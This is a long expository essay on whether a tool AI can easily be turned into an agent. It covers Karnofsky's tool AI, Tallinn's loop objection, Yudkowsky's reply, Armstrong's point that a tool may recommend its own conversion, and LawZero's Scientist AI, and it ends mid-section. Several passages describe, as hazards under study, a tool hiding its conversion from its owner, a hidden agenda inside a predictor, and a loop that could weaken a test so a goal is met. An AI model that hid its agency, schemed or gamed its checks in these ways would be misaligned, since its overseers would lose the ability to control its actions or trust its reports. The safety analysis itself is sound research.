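# Can a tool AI easily be turned into an agent, and does that defeat safety by restriction?

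## Tools, agents and the kinds of restriction at issue

Tool AI is a proposed way to gain the benefits of very capable artificial intelligence without letting it act. The system computes and reports an answer, and people decide what to do about it and carry that out. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the example of a drug research tool that learns from chemical structures with known effects and sorts new structures into useful and useless ones. Doctors then run the trials and decide what to give to patients. An agent, by contrast, chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal and observes the results as it goes.

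Building tool AI instead of agents is one form of restriction-based safety, which limits what an AI system can do, how developers train it, who can access it or how much computation it uses. Other approaches try to give the system good goals. Critics object that someone can easily turn a capable tool into an agent by adding a prompt, a small program or a little further training, and that the system is then no longer safe.

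### Karnofsky's definition

Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) drew the distinction between tools and agents in the form that later writers took up. Karnofsky was then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, which people had repeatedly asked to assess the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. The Institute expected such an AI to maximise a utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes, and wanted researchers to work out one that humanity could live with. Karnofsky put the chance of a bad result above 90 per cent even if a hundred experts had checked the formula, and he thought the Institute had overlooked an alternative.

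On his account, both kinds of system first use existing data to calculate which action would do best on some measure. The tool then tells its user what that action is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions also scored well. The agent instead executes the action.

His example was Google Maps. The program compares possible routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change some settings and look at another. A self-driving car could run the same calculation and then steer itself along the chosen route.

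Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a tool's output to be deceptive, because neither step of its program instructs it to bring anything about in the world. It might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but that would be an ordinary error. He distinguished tool AI from "oracle AI" as the Institute discussed it, which usually meant an agent with its own goals that people confine and question.

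Karnofsky also believed that nearly all modern programs calculate in a distinct step, which lets programmers choose what the program does with the result. Watson, the quiz-playing system, answered aloud on *Jeopardy!*, but it could have listed its top candidate answers with a score for each. Much of the later dispute goes back to this observation, because if one programmer can leave out the step that acts on the result, another can add it. Others had told Karnofsky that teams racing for power would build agents, and he answered that the proper remedy was security measures to stop them. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Institute replied, according to the encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong, that tool AI raised similar difficulties of specification and safety.

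Karnofsky's definition of a tool is less clear when the tool has to gather data. His tool takes its data as fixed, but a useful tool often needs to look things up. He allowed it a small set of safe, pre-approved actions for this, and he allowed people to drop some of their own review steps once these had proved reliable. A system that runs its own searches, and later runs them without review, has moved some way towards agency, and it would be hard to say exactly when it became an agent.

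### Agency in degrees

*The AI Agent Index* (2025) acknowledges that no definition of "AI agent" is widely accepted. It instead uses four properties that a system can have to varying degrees: it can reach a goal without exact instructions, it affects the world with little human mediation, it acts as if pursuing an objective, and it makes and follows long plans. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists four others (persistence, autonomy, goal-direction and an open environment) and adds that none of them is new in itself. For example, long-running services already persist, and planning programs already pursue objectives.

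A shorter scheme is more useful for the question of converting a tool into an agent, because a person can withhold or supply each of its parts. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be brilliant but has none. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal. A classifier that estimates probabilities from its data has no such preference, but it gains one if its designers arbitrarily give one category double weight.

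Four familiar systems come out roughly as follows.

| System | Intelligence | Affordances | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Very high, in one game | Displays a move | High: winning over losing |
| Chatbot | Broad | Shows text to a person, who may act on it | Moderate: from its training and from the user's request |
| Coding agent | Broad, strongest in software | Edits files, runs programs, often reaches the internet | High for the length of a task |
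| Self-driving car | Narrow | Moves a vehicle on public roads | High: the destination, weighed against safety and traffic rules |

Karnofsky listed a chess engine, Rybka, among the programs that people can use as tools, whereas Bengio and colleagues count a chess-playing AI as goal-directed. The two judgements are compatible, since Karnofsky looked at what a program does with its result and Bengio's group looked at whether it ranks outcomes. Together they imply that a thoroughly goal-directed system can still be a harmless tool, so long as all it can do is show a move. Its harmlessness then depends on its narrow knowledge and lack of affordances. The same engine could make the moves itself if it were connected to a robot arm.

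In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) graded four systems on their own scales from 0 to 5. On efficacy, the power to change one's surroundings, they gave 1 to the Go program AlphaGo, 2 to ChatGPT-3.5, 3 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with software tools, and 4 to a Waymo self-driving car. ChatGPT-3.5 scores above zero because its answers influence what people think and do. On generality, the car ranks below both language models, with a 2 to their 3. These grades are judgements rather than measurements, and both language models are several generations old. The paper also remarks that the same model can have very different profiles depending on its environment and the tools people give it, and this point has lasted better than the grades. The grades cannot show how large that effect is, because ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differ in the underlying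 model as well as in the tools.

### How developers make and run a model

A present-day language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, usually the largest of several training stages, developers give the model enormous quantities of text and gradually adjust the weights so that it gives a higher probability to the actual continuation of each passage. This makes the model a predictor. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) hold that such a model is not goal-directed as a predictor but can easily become goal-directed. It learned from text written by people with aims, so a prompt that describes someone with a goal tends to produce the words and plans of someone with that goal.

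Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, such as instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model makes an attempt, a person or an automatic check scores it, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the general form: a learner observes its environment, acts, receives a reward and tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. That is close to a definition of an agent, and reinforcement learning is the usual way to make a model good at long tasks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, though more computation in the initial training still helps.

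A trained model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run or retrain the model. Some developers publish this file, which makes the model open-weight. Others keep it on their own servers and let customers send questions to the model.

By itself the finished model takes in text and returns text. Everything else comes from the scaffold (also called a wrapper or harness), the program around the model. For an agent, the scaffold works in a loop:

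1. It puts the goal, a list of available software tools and a record of events so far into the prompt.
2. The model returns text that names the next step, for instance a command to run.
3. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the record.
4. It calls the model again with the longer record, until the model returns a signal that the task is finished.

A chatbot has a thinner scaffold, which shows one reply and waits for a person. The weights underneath may be the same.

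This arrangement only partly fits Karnofsky's scheme. His final step, in which the system either displays the chosen action or executes it, now happens largely in the scaffold, where a programmer can see and change it. The calculation before that step happens mostly in the weights, and no programmer wrote it, whereas Karnofsky had in mind designers who could point to the calculation in their code. Some chess programs, for example, explicitly search a tree of moves, but a trained network can also propose a good move at once, with any planning implicit in its learned behaviour.

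### Conversion and emergent agency

People can deliberately convert a tool into an agent through prompts, scaffolds or further training. Bengio and colleagues describe a simple method, in which someone asks the system what to do to achieve a goal, does it, feeds the resulting observations back in, and asks again. They also mention that users might make this change inadvertently. An office that automates its routine of asking and then acting has built such a loop, even if nobody there thinks of it as an agent.

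Emergent agency is goal-directed behaviour that arises in a system without its makers intending it. Suppose that developers reward a question-answering system for the long-run accuracy of its forecasts. One way to score well is to make the world easier to forecast, and the system can influence the world because people act on its answers. More subtly, a forecast can change the event it predicts. A published prediction about an election can shift the vote, and if several different predictions would each come true once published, the system determines the outcome by choosing which one to give.

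Emergent agency and conversion need different remedies. Developers can address emergent agency by changing how they train the system and what they ask it. Conversion involves someone who wants an agent, and improving the original training doesn't change what that person wants. Bengio's group present their design as protection against accidental loss of control. For protection against misuse, they look to security, law, and a second copy of the system that estimates the risk of harm from an answer and blocks it if the risk is too high.

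### Four kinds of restriction

Restriction on action means withholding some or all of a system's means of acting. Karnofsky's tool is the complete case, since it only displays its output on a screen. A driving system that can only drive is a partial case. A related measure is to give the system no memory between questions, so that it can't carry a plan from one to the next.

Restrictions on training keep real-world outcomes out of the reward. Fornasiere and colleagues at the research organisation LawZero, who work on Yoshua Bengio's design for a predictor without goals of its own, call their version consequence invariance. The training process gets no signal about what followed from a prediction, so it cannot teach the system to bias its predictions towards a preferred result. This excludes standard reinforcement learning and any training objective that rewards expected future performance.

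Access restrictions cover who may hold the weights, who may send questions, and what they may ask. Fornasiere and colleagues expect that access to their own system would need to be restricted and regulated. They suggest a public version that answers factual questions but refuses questions about how an agent would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do in the user's position to make LSD.

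Restriction on scale limits the computation used to train or run a system, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants legal caps of this kind. Bengio and colleagues give the reasoning behind such a cap when they argue that more dangerous plans take more computation, so both the probability and the severity of a loss of control rise with the computing power devoted to agents. They do not apply this reasoning to their own predictor, which they expect to become safer and more accurate with more computation.

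Three of these restrictions correspond to the pillars. Limits on action reduce affordances, limits on training reduce goal-directedness, and limits on scale reduce intelligence. Limits on access correspond to no pillar. They leave the system unchanged and determine who can undo the other restrictions. In 2025 Bengio's group claimed that eliminating any one pillar would mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk. The milder wording in the 2026 LawZero paper is that doing so "substantially reduces the associated risks". Both claims concern a system from which the pillar stays missing, so whether they apply depends on who is able to restore it.

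### What "easily" could mean

The objection that a tool easily becomes an agent conflates three questions. One is whether a tool can be converted into an agent at all. For this question, a loop that sends emails on a model's advice would count as a success, even if the emails were bad.

Another question is how capable the resulting agent is. A system that loses track of its task after five steps is an agent by definition but poses very little threat. A useful assessment would therefore compare the converted system with agents that developers trained for long tasks from the start, and weigh its performance against the skill, data and computation the conversion requires.

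It also matters who would turn the tool into an agent. They would need the weights or the ability to query the model, the skill and money to convert it, and a strong enough desire for an agent. The candidates include the tool's own developer. Conversion might be easy for anyone but produce only a weak agent, or it might produce a powerful agent but be possible only for a few companies with very large computing budgets. A restriction that is useless in one of these cases could work well in the other.

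## The case that any capable tool can be made into an agent

A year before Karnofsky published his essay, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, debated whether a tool AI would remain a tool. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype, was trying to persuade Karnofsky that the Singularity Institute's work was valuable. In emails after the call, he made an objection that is still made in the same form: an AI that only answers questions is inherently unstable because someone can connect it to a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal, which repeatedly queries the AI for the next action and carries it out. Tallinn's example was a program that keeps querying the AI about which packets of data to send to the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere.

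*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the idea of tool AI to this exchange, but its own argument against tools is economic. Tallinn's objection is only that turning a tool into an agent takes little work, so it would hold even if nobody stood to gain from an agent.

### From advice to action

Karnofsky wrote out his tool for Tallinn as a few lines of code, which go through every possible action and report the one whose predicted outcome best fits the user's request. In symbols, the tool computes

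```
a* = arg max U( f(a, D) )    over all actions a in A
```

where A is the set of possible actions, D is the data, f(a, D) is the predicted outcome of action a, and U is the score. The expression "arg max" picks out the action that scores highest.

The objection starts from the claim that working out what to do is the hard part. To find a good action, a tool has to interpret the request, model the relevant part of the world and foresee consequences, just as an agent does. Carrying out the answer is comparatively easy when it is in a form that machines accept. A command, an email and an order to a stockbroker are all text, and a program that can display text can usually send it too.

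Karnofsky's tool gives one recommendation per question, because D never changes. A scaffold lifts this limit by adding each action and its observed result to D before it asks again, and the whole conversion fits in a few lines:

```
record = [goal]
repeat:
    answer = tool("Which next step would best serve the goal?", record)
    if answer is "finished": stop
    observation = execute(answer)
    record = record + [answer, observation]
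```

Replacing "execute" with "display" and deleting "repeat" turns the agent back into Karnofsky's tool. Critics therefore conclude that a rule permitting the tool but forbidding the agent would restrict only these few lines, while the part that is hard to build would remain legal and available.

Suppose a shop's software has a function that averages a list of prices, and two automatic tests for it. One test checks that the average of 2 and 4 is 3. The other checks that the average of an empty list is 0. Someone starts the loop with the goal "make both tests pass".

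| Round | Question | Answer | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Next step, given only the goal? | Run the tests | The loop runs them | One passes; the other stops with a division by zero |
| 2 | Next step, given the test results? | Show the averaging function | The loop prints the code | The function divides the total by the number of prices, with no check for an empty list |
| 3 | Next step, given the code as well? | Return "no value" for an empty list, then test again | The loop edits the file and runs the tests | One passes; the other expected 0 and got "no value" |
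| 4 | Next step, given the failed repair? | Return 0 instead, then test again | The loop edits the file and runs the tests | Both pass |
| 5 | Next step, given that both pass? | Finished | The loop stops | None |

In every round the tool only answers a question. A programmer could reach the same repair by copying the suggestions into a terminal and pasting the results back, and the loop just automates those steps. The loop still improves on a single answer from the tool, because it lets the tool respond to results. The suggestion in round 3 was wrong, and the tool could correct it only because the loop had tried it and recorded the failure.

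The conversion also removes the programmer's review of each suggestion. In the example, changing the second test to accept "no value" would have met the stated goal, and the loop would have executed that suggestion like any other. A programmer who read it first would probably have rejected it.

### A tool without memory

Some safeguards inside a tool do nothing to prevent it from being turned into an agent. For example, Bengio and colleagues design their predictor, the Scientist AI, to keep no memory between questions. They think goal-directedness requires a persistent state, because a system has to keep track of a goal to pursue it. But in section 3.7.5 of their paper, they concede that feeding the system's outputs and new observations back into the next query would turn it into an agent, which they want to avoid.

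The record in the pseudocode does this. The goal and the history of the repair were in a text file outside the tool, so the tool could have forgotten everything between rounds without affecting the result. A lack of memory may well make it harder for a plan to develop unnoticed inside the system, but it doesn't hinder a person who keeps notes for it.

### Predictions relabelled as moves

A LessWrong commenter on the Scientist AI paper goes further and questions whether the distinction between a predictor and an agent lies in the model at all. Bengio's group had contrasted a chess-playing AI with a classifier. The commenter replied that one could easily train an AI to classify chess moves by quality, and that this classifier would become a player, with no change to the model, as soon as someone labelled its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications".

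Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) built something very close to this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They trained neural networks of up to 270 million parameters by supervised learning, in which a network learns to reproduce answers it is given. The answers came from Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, which had evaluated the legal moves in positions from 10 million games, producing 15 billion data points. As the post *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search* explains, the largest network was given a position and a possible move, and it predicted the probability of winning that Stockfish would assign after that move. A surrounding system then played the move with the highest prediction.

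The post originally cast doubt on this player's strength, but it was updated to say the player is as good as described after the researchers pointed to unpublished results. Selecting the top-rated move therefore produced a strong player, though the post also reports quirks in its play that required workarounds.

If the surrounding system selected the lowest-rated move instead, the same network would produce a player that tries to lose. This partly supports Bengio's group, since the preference for winning or losing comes entirely from the selection rule, not the network. But a network without preferences offers little protection, because anyone can add a preference with a single line of code.

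Defenders of the paper replied in the same discussion that the distinction still matters. They argued that an agent chooses its outputs for their effects, so the outputs will change if people plan to respond differently. A good predictor's outputs, they said, follow a standard such as truth, whatever anyone intends to do with them. The chess network fits this description because its ratings are the same whether someone plays the best move, plays the worst or just studies the list. The defenders accepted that a feedback loop could turn such a system into a dangerous agent, but thought it important that people could choose not to build the loop. Their opponent answered that many users would take the most direct route, for instance by asking which code to put into a robot and then putting it there.

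### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky's 2012 reply to Karnofsky is mainly relevant to the first step of the argument, the claim that the tool already does the hard part. He argued that a planning tool and an agent would be much more alike in their internal workings than in their outward behavior. For example, both would need a predictive model of the world and some way to identify the user within it.

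Yudkowsky also objected that no real planner can go through all possible actions the way Karnofsky's code does. A route planner uses shortcuts that ignore most routes, and some of these shortcuts guarantee only that the result is within a known factor of the best. For Rubik's Cube, researchers needed 15 years to prove that some position takes at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. They did this by studying the structure of the puzzle and writing new software. He thought a tool that found better solutions than people had would need to do original research and write its own code. If he is right, a very capable tool does much of what people associate with agents before anyone adds a loop.

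Yudkowsky was equally doubtful about the step in which the tool reports to its user. The chess computer Deep Blue could justify a move only with a tree of billions of possible continuations. A future tool might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could verify for themselves that the protein folds as predicted. A person who carries out answers they cannot check does the same thing as the "execute" line, only more slowly, so the tool is then an agent in most respects that matter for safety.

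He thought tool AI might turn out to be the right design, but denied that it was the obvious one and wanted specialists to judge its risks. Against Karnofsky's view that software normally makes suggestions to people, he listed programs that act without waiting for a person's approval: those that reallocate a computer's memory, apply a car's stability control, run factory robots, and place trading orders within microseconds. These examples show that engineers routinely let programs act on their own calculations, though not that a general planner would be safe or effective if it did so.

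### A tool that recommends its own conversion

In the loop argument, someone sets out to build an agent. Stuart Armstrong, who has written several papers on question-answering AI, described how the tool itself could suggest doing so. His post *Tools want to become agents* starts with a tool that has to find the best plan for some goal within its owner's resources, such as money, energy and social influence. The best plans use those resources most effectively, and the resources include the tool, which is intelligent, potentially powerful and perhaps able to improve itself. For almost any goal, then, the best plan would be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

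The plan need not openly propose turning the tool into an agent. It might be a complicated scheme that does this as a side effect, or it might involve copying the software into an agent's design. It might also lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice. For most of this, the word "want" in the title is a figure of speech, because the argument only requires the tool to search for the highest-scoring plan. However, Armstrong adds that a tool with suitable preferences might hide the conversion from its owner.

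A small company might ask a language model how to keep its website running overnight with no staff on duty. A sensible answer is to give an AI system access to the server and let it restart whatever fails. This advice is honest and probably good, and if the company follows it using the same model, it will have turned the tool into an agent based on the tool's own answer.

One critic in the comments on the post proposed telling the tool to do a limited task and stop. The critic said that someone who asks Google Maps for the way to Tunbridge Wells doesn't get a route to Timbuktu. The reply was that a tool can suggest a plan and stop as instructed, but the plan can still make it an agent. Stopping the calculation doesn't limit the effects of carrying out the plan.

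Both points are sound, but they apply to different tools. Google Maps searches only among routes, so it cannot propose connecting itself to a steering wheel. Armstrong's argument requires a tool that searches among plans of every kind and represents itself as something its owner could use. It also requires a fairly open request, such as "find the best way to reach this goal", because "list three suppliers of steel pipe" leaves little room for the tool to propose turning itself into an agent. A person still has to carry out the plan, so an owner who recognises the proposal can reject it. A further reply in the comments defended the claim for a toy setup with a hypothetical tool and a hypothetical agent, and described extending it to realistic cases as a much longer project.

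### How good an agent the loop makes

Tallinn asked Karnofsky whether adding a main loop to his tool would be rather trivial. "Probably though not definitely", Karnofsky answered. He was unsure because a program that can only send packets of data might achieve less than a well-funded and able-bodied person. He thought the usual response, that a far more intelligent system would find a way around such limits, was probably correct too. The loop that repaired the averaging function needed only permission to edit one file and run two tests, which it had, but a loop with the goal of opening a factory would need a bank account, legal standing and people willing to work for it, and writing the loop does not provide these.

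Even with the necessary access, the argument shows only that conversion is possible. The loop carries out the tool's mistakes as well as its good answers. Suppose that each answer is right with probability p, that mistakes are independent, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is p to the power n. If p is 99 per cent, a five-step task succeeds about 95 per cent of the time and a hundred-step task only about 37 per cent. These assumptions are too pessimistic where the loop can detect and undo a mistake, as it did in round 3, and too optimistic where one mistake makes the next more likely. How well real models do in such loops has to be measured and can't be worked out from the pseudocode.

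The argument also depends on the tool being able to rank actions in unfamiliar situations. An agent that acts on its own answers will sometimes reach situations that are rare in its training data, including some created by its own errors. Chess is a favourable case because the rules list the legal moves and the network only has to rate them. In most other settings, the tool must first generate the candidate actions. Karnofsky's code takes the set of actions as given and leaves nearly everything else to the prediction function. Tallinn complained that Karnofsky had hidden all the potential issues in this function. The complaint applies equally to the loop argument, which depends on the same function working.

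The loop also needs reliable feedback, most of all in the version that worried Tallinn more, where the master program could ask the tool for improvements to the tool's own code, install them and ask again. Karnofsky doubted that the tool could know which changes improved its judgement in general. He expected its prediction method to be a copy of the human one, which had evolved through millions of years of trial and error in the real world. Tallinn replied that evolution had worked with poor materials and had selected for the survival of genes, so there was probably plenty left to improve. Neither had evidence to settle this. In the repair example, two tests showed immediately whether a change had worked, but it is much less clear what would test for an improvement in general intelligence.

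Tallinn thought he could present Karnofsky with a dilemma. Either the tool is safe only because it is well below human level at something crucial, such as programming or predicting people, or it merely seems safe because people have considered only narrow uses of it. This argument is persuasive for a tool built for planning. The abilities that make its advice worth following over a long project would also make it effective in a loop that carries out its advice automatically, so a tool too weak to work in that loop would also be a poor adviser on the project.

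The argument that any capable tool can be made into an agent is less persuasive for tools that do something other than plan. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins may be more capable than any person at that task, but it cannot answer questions about what to do next. Someone could build a loop that proposes molecules, scores them with the program and orders the best from a laboratory. The result would be a narrow agent, and the person who wrote the loop would have done most of its planning. The argument therefore holds for general planners and for systems, such as large language models, that can answer questions about what to do next.

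By the end of the correspondence, Karnofsky thought the remaining disagreement was more about philosophy and intuitions about how people would use such an AI than about computer science. He still expected owners to keep a powerful tool under their own direction, if only because a greedy owner would not want to let it act on its own. Tallinn gave a probability of less than 10 per cent to a scenario in which the first general AI was the kind of tool Karnofsky described, had no harmful side effects and was never used to create an AI of another class.

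## The case for keeping AI a tool

Tallinn's loop shows how someone could turn a capable planner into an agent. It doesn't show whether a tool is safer than an agent until someone does this, or whether other measures could prevent it. Two recent proposals address these questions. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues at LawZero want to restrict AI by training a predictor that has no goals of its own. Anthony Aguirre wants laws against systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

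### A predictor that explains and answers

The Scientist AI has two parts. A world model proposes theories to explain the available data, and an inference machine uses these theories to answer questions. Each question consists of a context X and a statement Y, and the answer is the probability that Y is true given X. For example, X might describe a patient who takes a certain drug, and Y might be that the patient's blood pressure falls within a week.

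Both parts follow Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The weight of a theory T, given the data D, is

```
P(T | D)  is proportional to  P(T) × P(D | T)
```

where P(T) is the prior, the theory's weight before anyone looks at the data, and P(D | T) is the likelihood, the probability that the theory gives to the data. The prior favours short theories and halves with every extra bit it takes to write the theory down. To answer a question, the inference machine averages the predictions of the theories according to their weights.

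This averaging is already a safety measure. Suppose two equally short theories about a new drug fit the trial data equally well, but one implies a 40 per cent risk of liver damage and the other implies none. The average is 20 per cent, which is a reason for caution. Bengio and colleagues point out that ordinary training methods do not push a network to account for both theories, so it may settle on the reassuring one and confidently report no risk.

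Bengio's group separates the world model from the inference machine because describing how something works is often much simpler than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on one page of code, but nobody can compute perfect play, and strong play takes a large neural network. AlphaGo surpassed human players by training on games generated from those rules. The inference machine would similarly learn from examples generated by the world model, whose number is limited only by computing power. Its training also has a single best solution, the correct probability given the data and the prior. For these reasons, the group expects extra computation to make the system safer as well as more accurate.

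They acknowledge that this expectation could fail, because no search is guaranteed to find every good theory, and the average may leave out the one that would have predicted a harm. As of 2025, researchers had tried the proposed training methods only on narrow domains, with theories short enough for fairly small networks. In the short term, the group has a more modest plan to fine-tune existing language models to estimate the risks of other systems' actions. They would train the full Scientist AI from scratch, because a model that began by imitating people might keep some human-like aims.

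### Treating text as evidence

Language models pick up human aims from their training text. LawZero's remedy is to rewrite that text so that each passage becomes a statement about who said what, and when. Fornasiere and colleagues call this contextualization and give the example of Ptolemy, who wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth. His claim is false, but it is true that he wrote it.

They also imagine an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". A language model trained on this text would tend to repeat the claim, and each further copy would strengthen that tendency. After contextualization, the system would only learn more about the people who make the claim.

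The rewritten data have a separate form reserved for direct measurements, the results of programs that have been run, and proven statements. Almost everything else is recorded as somebody's claim. When a record shows that a person claimed X, the system has to consider "X is true" as one possible explanation and estimate its probability. The person might instead have been mistaken or wanted to sell something. A user can then ask whether a drug is safe, not just whether an expert would call it safe. A system that only imitates people can answer the second question, but its answer is no better than what experts are willing to say.

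The approach depends heavily on the system interpreting the factual form as intended. Outside science and mathematics, the data contain few direct facts, so the system would have to learn what "X is true" means mostly from people's claims about X. LawZero's researchers assume it will learn the intended meaning, because one underlying fact can explain many claims by different people in different languages. They treat this as an assumption to test, for instance by checking that the system answers paraphrases and translations of the same question consistently. They have also specified what the rewriting step must achieve, but not a complete procedure for doing it.

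### Training that ignores consequences

Contextualization is meant to stop the system from copying goals from text. The other familiar source of goals is reward for real-world results, and LawZero's consequence invariance excludes it. Training would change only the Scientist AI's own parameters, to fit a fixed set of data.

This restriction also applies to the developers, who may not choose between versions of the predictor based on what happened after people used its answers. For example, a company that tried two versions on its customers and kept the one whose forecasts led to more sales would be rewarding forecasts for their effects, even if no reward appeared in the training code. The company could record the customers' behaviour and include it in later training data, but only as ordinary evidence about the world. Many companies would find this rule hard to follow, since customers' reactions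 are one of their main guides to improving a product.

The predictor can still answer questions about consequences, including the consequences of its own answers. For example, it could estimate how a rise in interest rates would affect unemployment. Training would correct it if the estimate was wrong, but never because unemployment went up.

Having no memory between questions is another safeguard against hidden goals, but Bengio and colleagues warn that a hidden agent could still work out its situation from details in the question. They suggest leaving out any mention of the AI, or stipulating in the question that the AI has no connection to the outside world.

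The last safeguard Bengio's group propose is the prior, which gives higher probability to theories that take fewer bits to write down. A theory in the world model might explain the data and also contain a hidden agenda, but the agenda takes extra bits. Ten extra bits cut the theory's prior probability by a factor of 1,024 (2^10), and twenty cut it by a factor of about a million. The group expect an elaborate agenda to need many more than ten. They add that such a theory would probably predict less well, because the network has limited computation and would use some of it for scheming.

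The penalty on longer theories is real but limited. Under Bayes' rule, a theory ten bits longer than another still ends up more probable if it makes the data more than 1,024 times as probable. The penalty also applies to the theories the world model produces, whereas a goal could develop in the weights of the neural network that evaluates them. We can learn little about those weights from a theory's description length.

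### The safety argument of 2026

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address this problem of goals in the weights by asking how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor by accident, either partway through or at the end.

A guardrail withholds the predictor's answer if the predictor estimates that giving it would raise the chance of a specified harm too much, compared with staying silent. A predictor counts as dangerous if its answers, taken together, would still push the risk of that harm above a set limit despite the guardrail. To exceed that limit, it would usually have to underestimate the risk repeatedly.

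The researchers then sort all possible predictors into groups with about the same training error. Their main theorem is

```
P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R
```

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any of these groups before training starts. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a group. For example, if R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

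The proof takes only a few lines because it just averages over the groups. Nearly all the difficulty is in showing that R and C are small, which the paper argues for but does not prove.

The argument about R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that fails to stop the chatbot from gradually harming 100 healthy users. Suppose this takes 100 wrong safety judgements per user, or 10,000 in all, and that one predictor in a hundred would make any given error. If the errors were independent, the share of predictors that make all of them would be 0.01 to the power 10,000, or 10 to the power −20,000. The researchers call these numbers illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence.

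Independence between errors is doubtful in the cases that matter most. A single bad habit, such as rating every friendly reply as harmless, could produce all 10,000 errors, and is much more likely to arise by accident than 10,000 separate mistakes. The paper partly addresses this by requiring training to include enough questions about harm for such a habit to show up as training error. It also concedes that the estimate of rarity could be badly wrong if the harmful errors barely affect the training error.

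One argument for keeping AI a tool is that nothing in training selects for dangerous predictors, because training gets no signal about what their answers lead to. This idea can be expressed as a symmetry: if two possible futures were equally likely beforehand, swapping them should make no difference to how training treats a predictor. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecasts influence its direction. A predictor that treats up and down symmetrically cannot steer the number to +5 from every starting point, since any pull towards +5 comes with an equal pull towards −5. It could, however, hold the number at zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The symmetry therefore rules out only some goals.

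According to the paper, nobody can directly compute R or C in practice. Researchers could train many networks and look for dangerous ones. Finding several would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not confirm it. R is especially hard to sample because it describes networks before training, when almost none of them predict well. The relevant figure for a finished product is the share of accurate networks that are dangerous, and random sampling would hardly ever find an accurate one.

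The argument also assumes that nobody has rigged the prior or the data, and that the guardrail would keep even an ideal predictor safe over a long period of use, in which many individually acceptable answers might add up to a harm. The theorem measures danger by the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign given the training data, so it offers no protection against a hazard if the data contain no sign of it.

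The paper also has a simpler result that doesn't depend on the claim about C, which some readers may doubt. If the predictor gets ever closer to the ideal one as computation increases, the guarded system becomes as safe as the ideal one. This holds only in the limit of infinite computation, which developers will never reach.

The paper gives reasons, though not a proof, to think that agency is unlikely to emerge inside the predictor. It explicitly excludes misuse and leaves the safety of agents built on top of the predictor to later work. Its abstract says that the guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". Wrapping the predictor in a loop violates none of the paper's assumptions about training, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the loop to fail.

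### Predictions that change what they predict

Even a predictor with no hidden goals can change the events it forecasts, as in the election example. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma. A predictor that ignores its own influence will make systematic errors, but one that accounts for it may gain an incentive to influence the world, because it can choose forecasts that come true as a result of being made.

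Two invented cases show how this can happen. In the first, savers stay calm unless a forecast puts the chance of a run on their bank at 50 per cent or more. In the second, drivers stay at home if a forecast puts the chance of a traffic jam that high.

| Event | Actual chance after a forecast below 50% | Actual chance after a forecast of 50% or more | Forecasts that turn out accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
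| Bank run | 5% | 90% | 5% and 90% |
| Traffic jam | 80% | 10% | None |

If depositors act on what they are told, a forecast that a bank will fail and a forecast that it will survive can each turn out to be accurate, so whoever chooses between them largely decides whether the bank survives. Any traffic forecast makes itself wrong if drivers change their routes to avoid the predicted congestion.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed, as a remedy, asking the predictor about a hypothetical world in which its answer has no influence, for instance because someone deletes it immediately. This removes the incentive to give a misleading answer, but the answer may be false in the real world. Suppose the chance of a traffic jam is 80 per cent without a forecast. If the system publishes that figure, most drivers stay at home and the real chance drops to 10 per cent. The warning may be useful, but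 it badly misinforms anyone who relies on the number to plan a journey.

The hypothetical world must also be consistent with what the system has learned. If a question assumes something impossible, the probability of the answer is undefined, and any number would satisfy the training objective. A system with a hidden goal could then pick whichever number served that goal, so Bengio's group would have the system reject contradictory questions and some extremely improbable ones.

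In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues handle the problem differently. They let the predictor take its influence into account, but they split the task in two. The predictor answers a series of conditional questions of the form "If the system published the forecast q, how likely would the event be?" Each of these has one correct answer. The scaffold around the predictor then looks for a forecast that would still be accurate after publication, which means a value that satisfies

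```
q = probability of the event if the system publishes q
```

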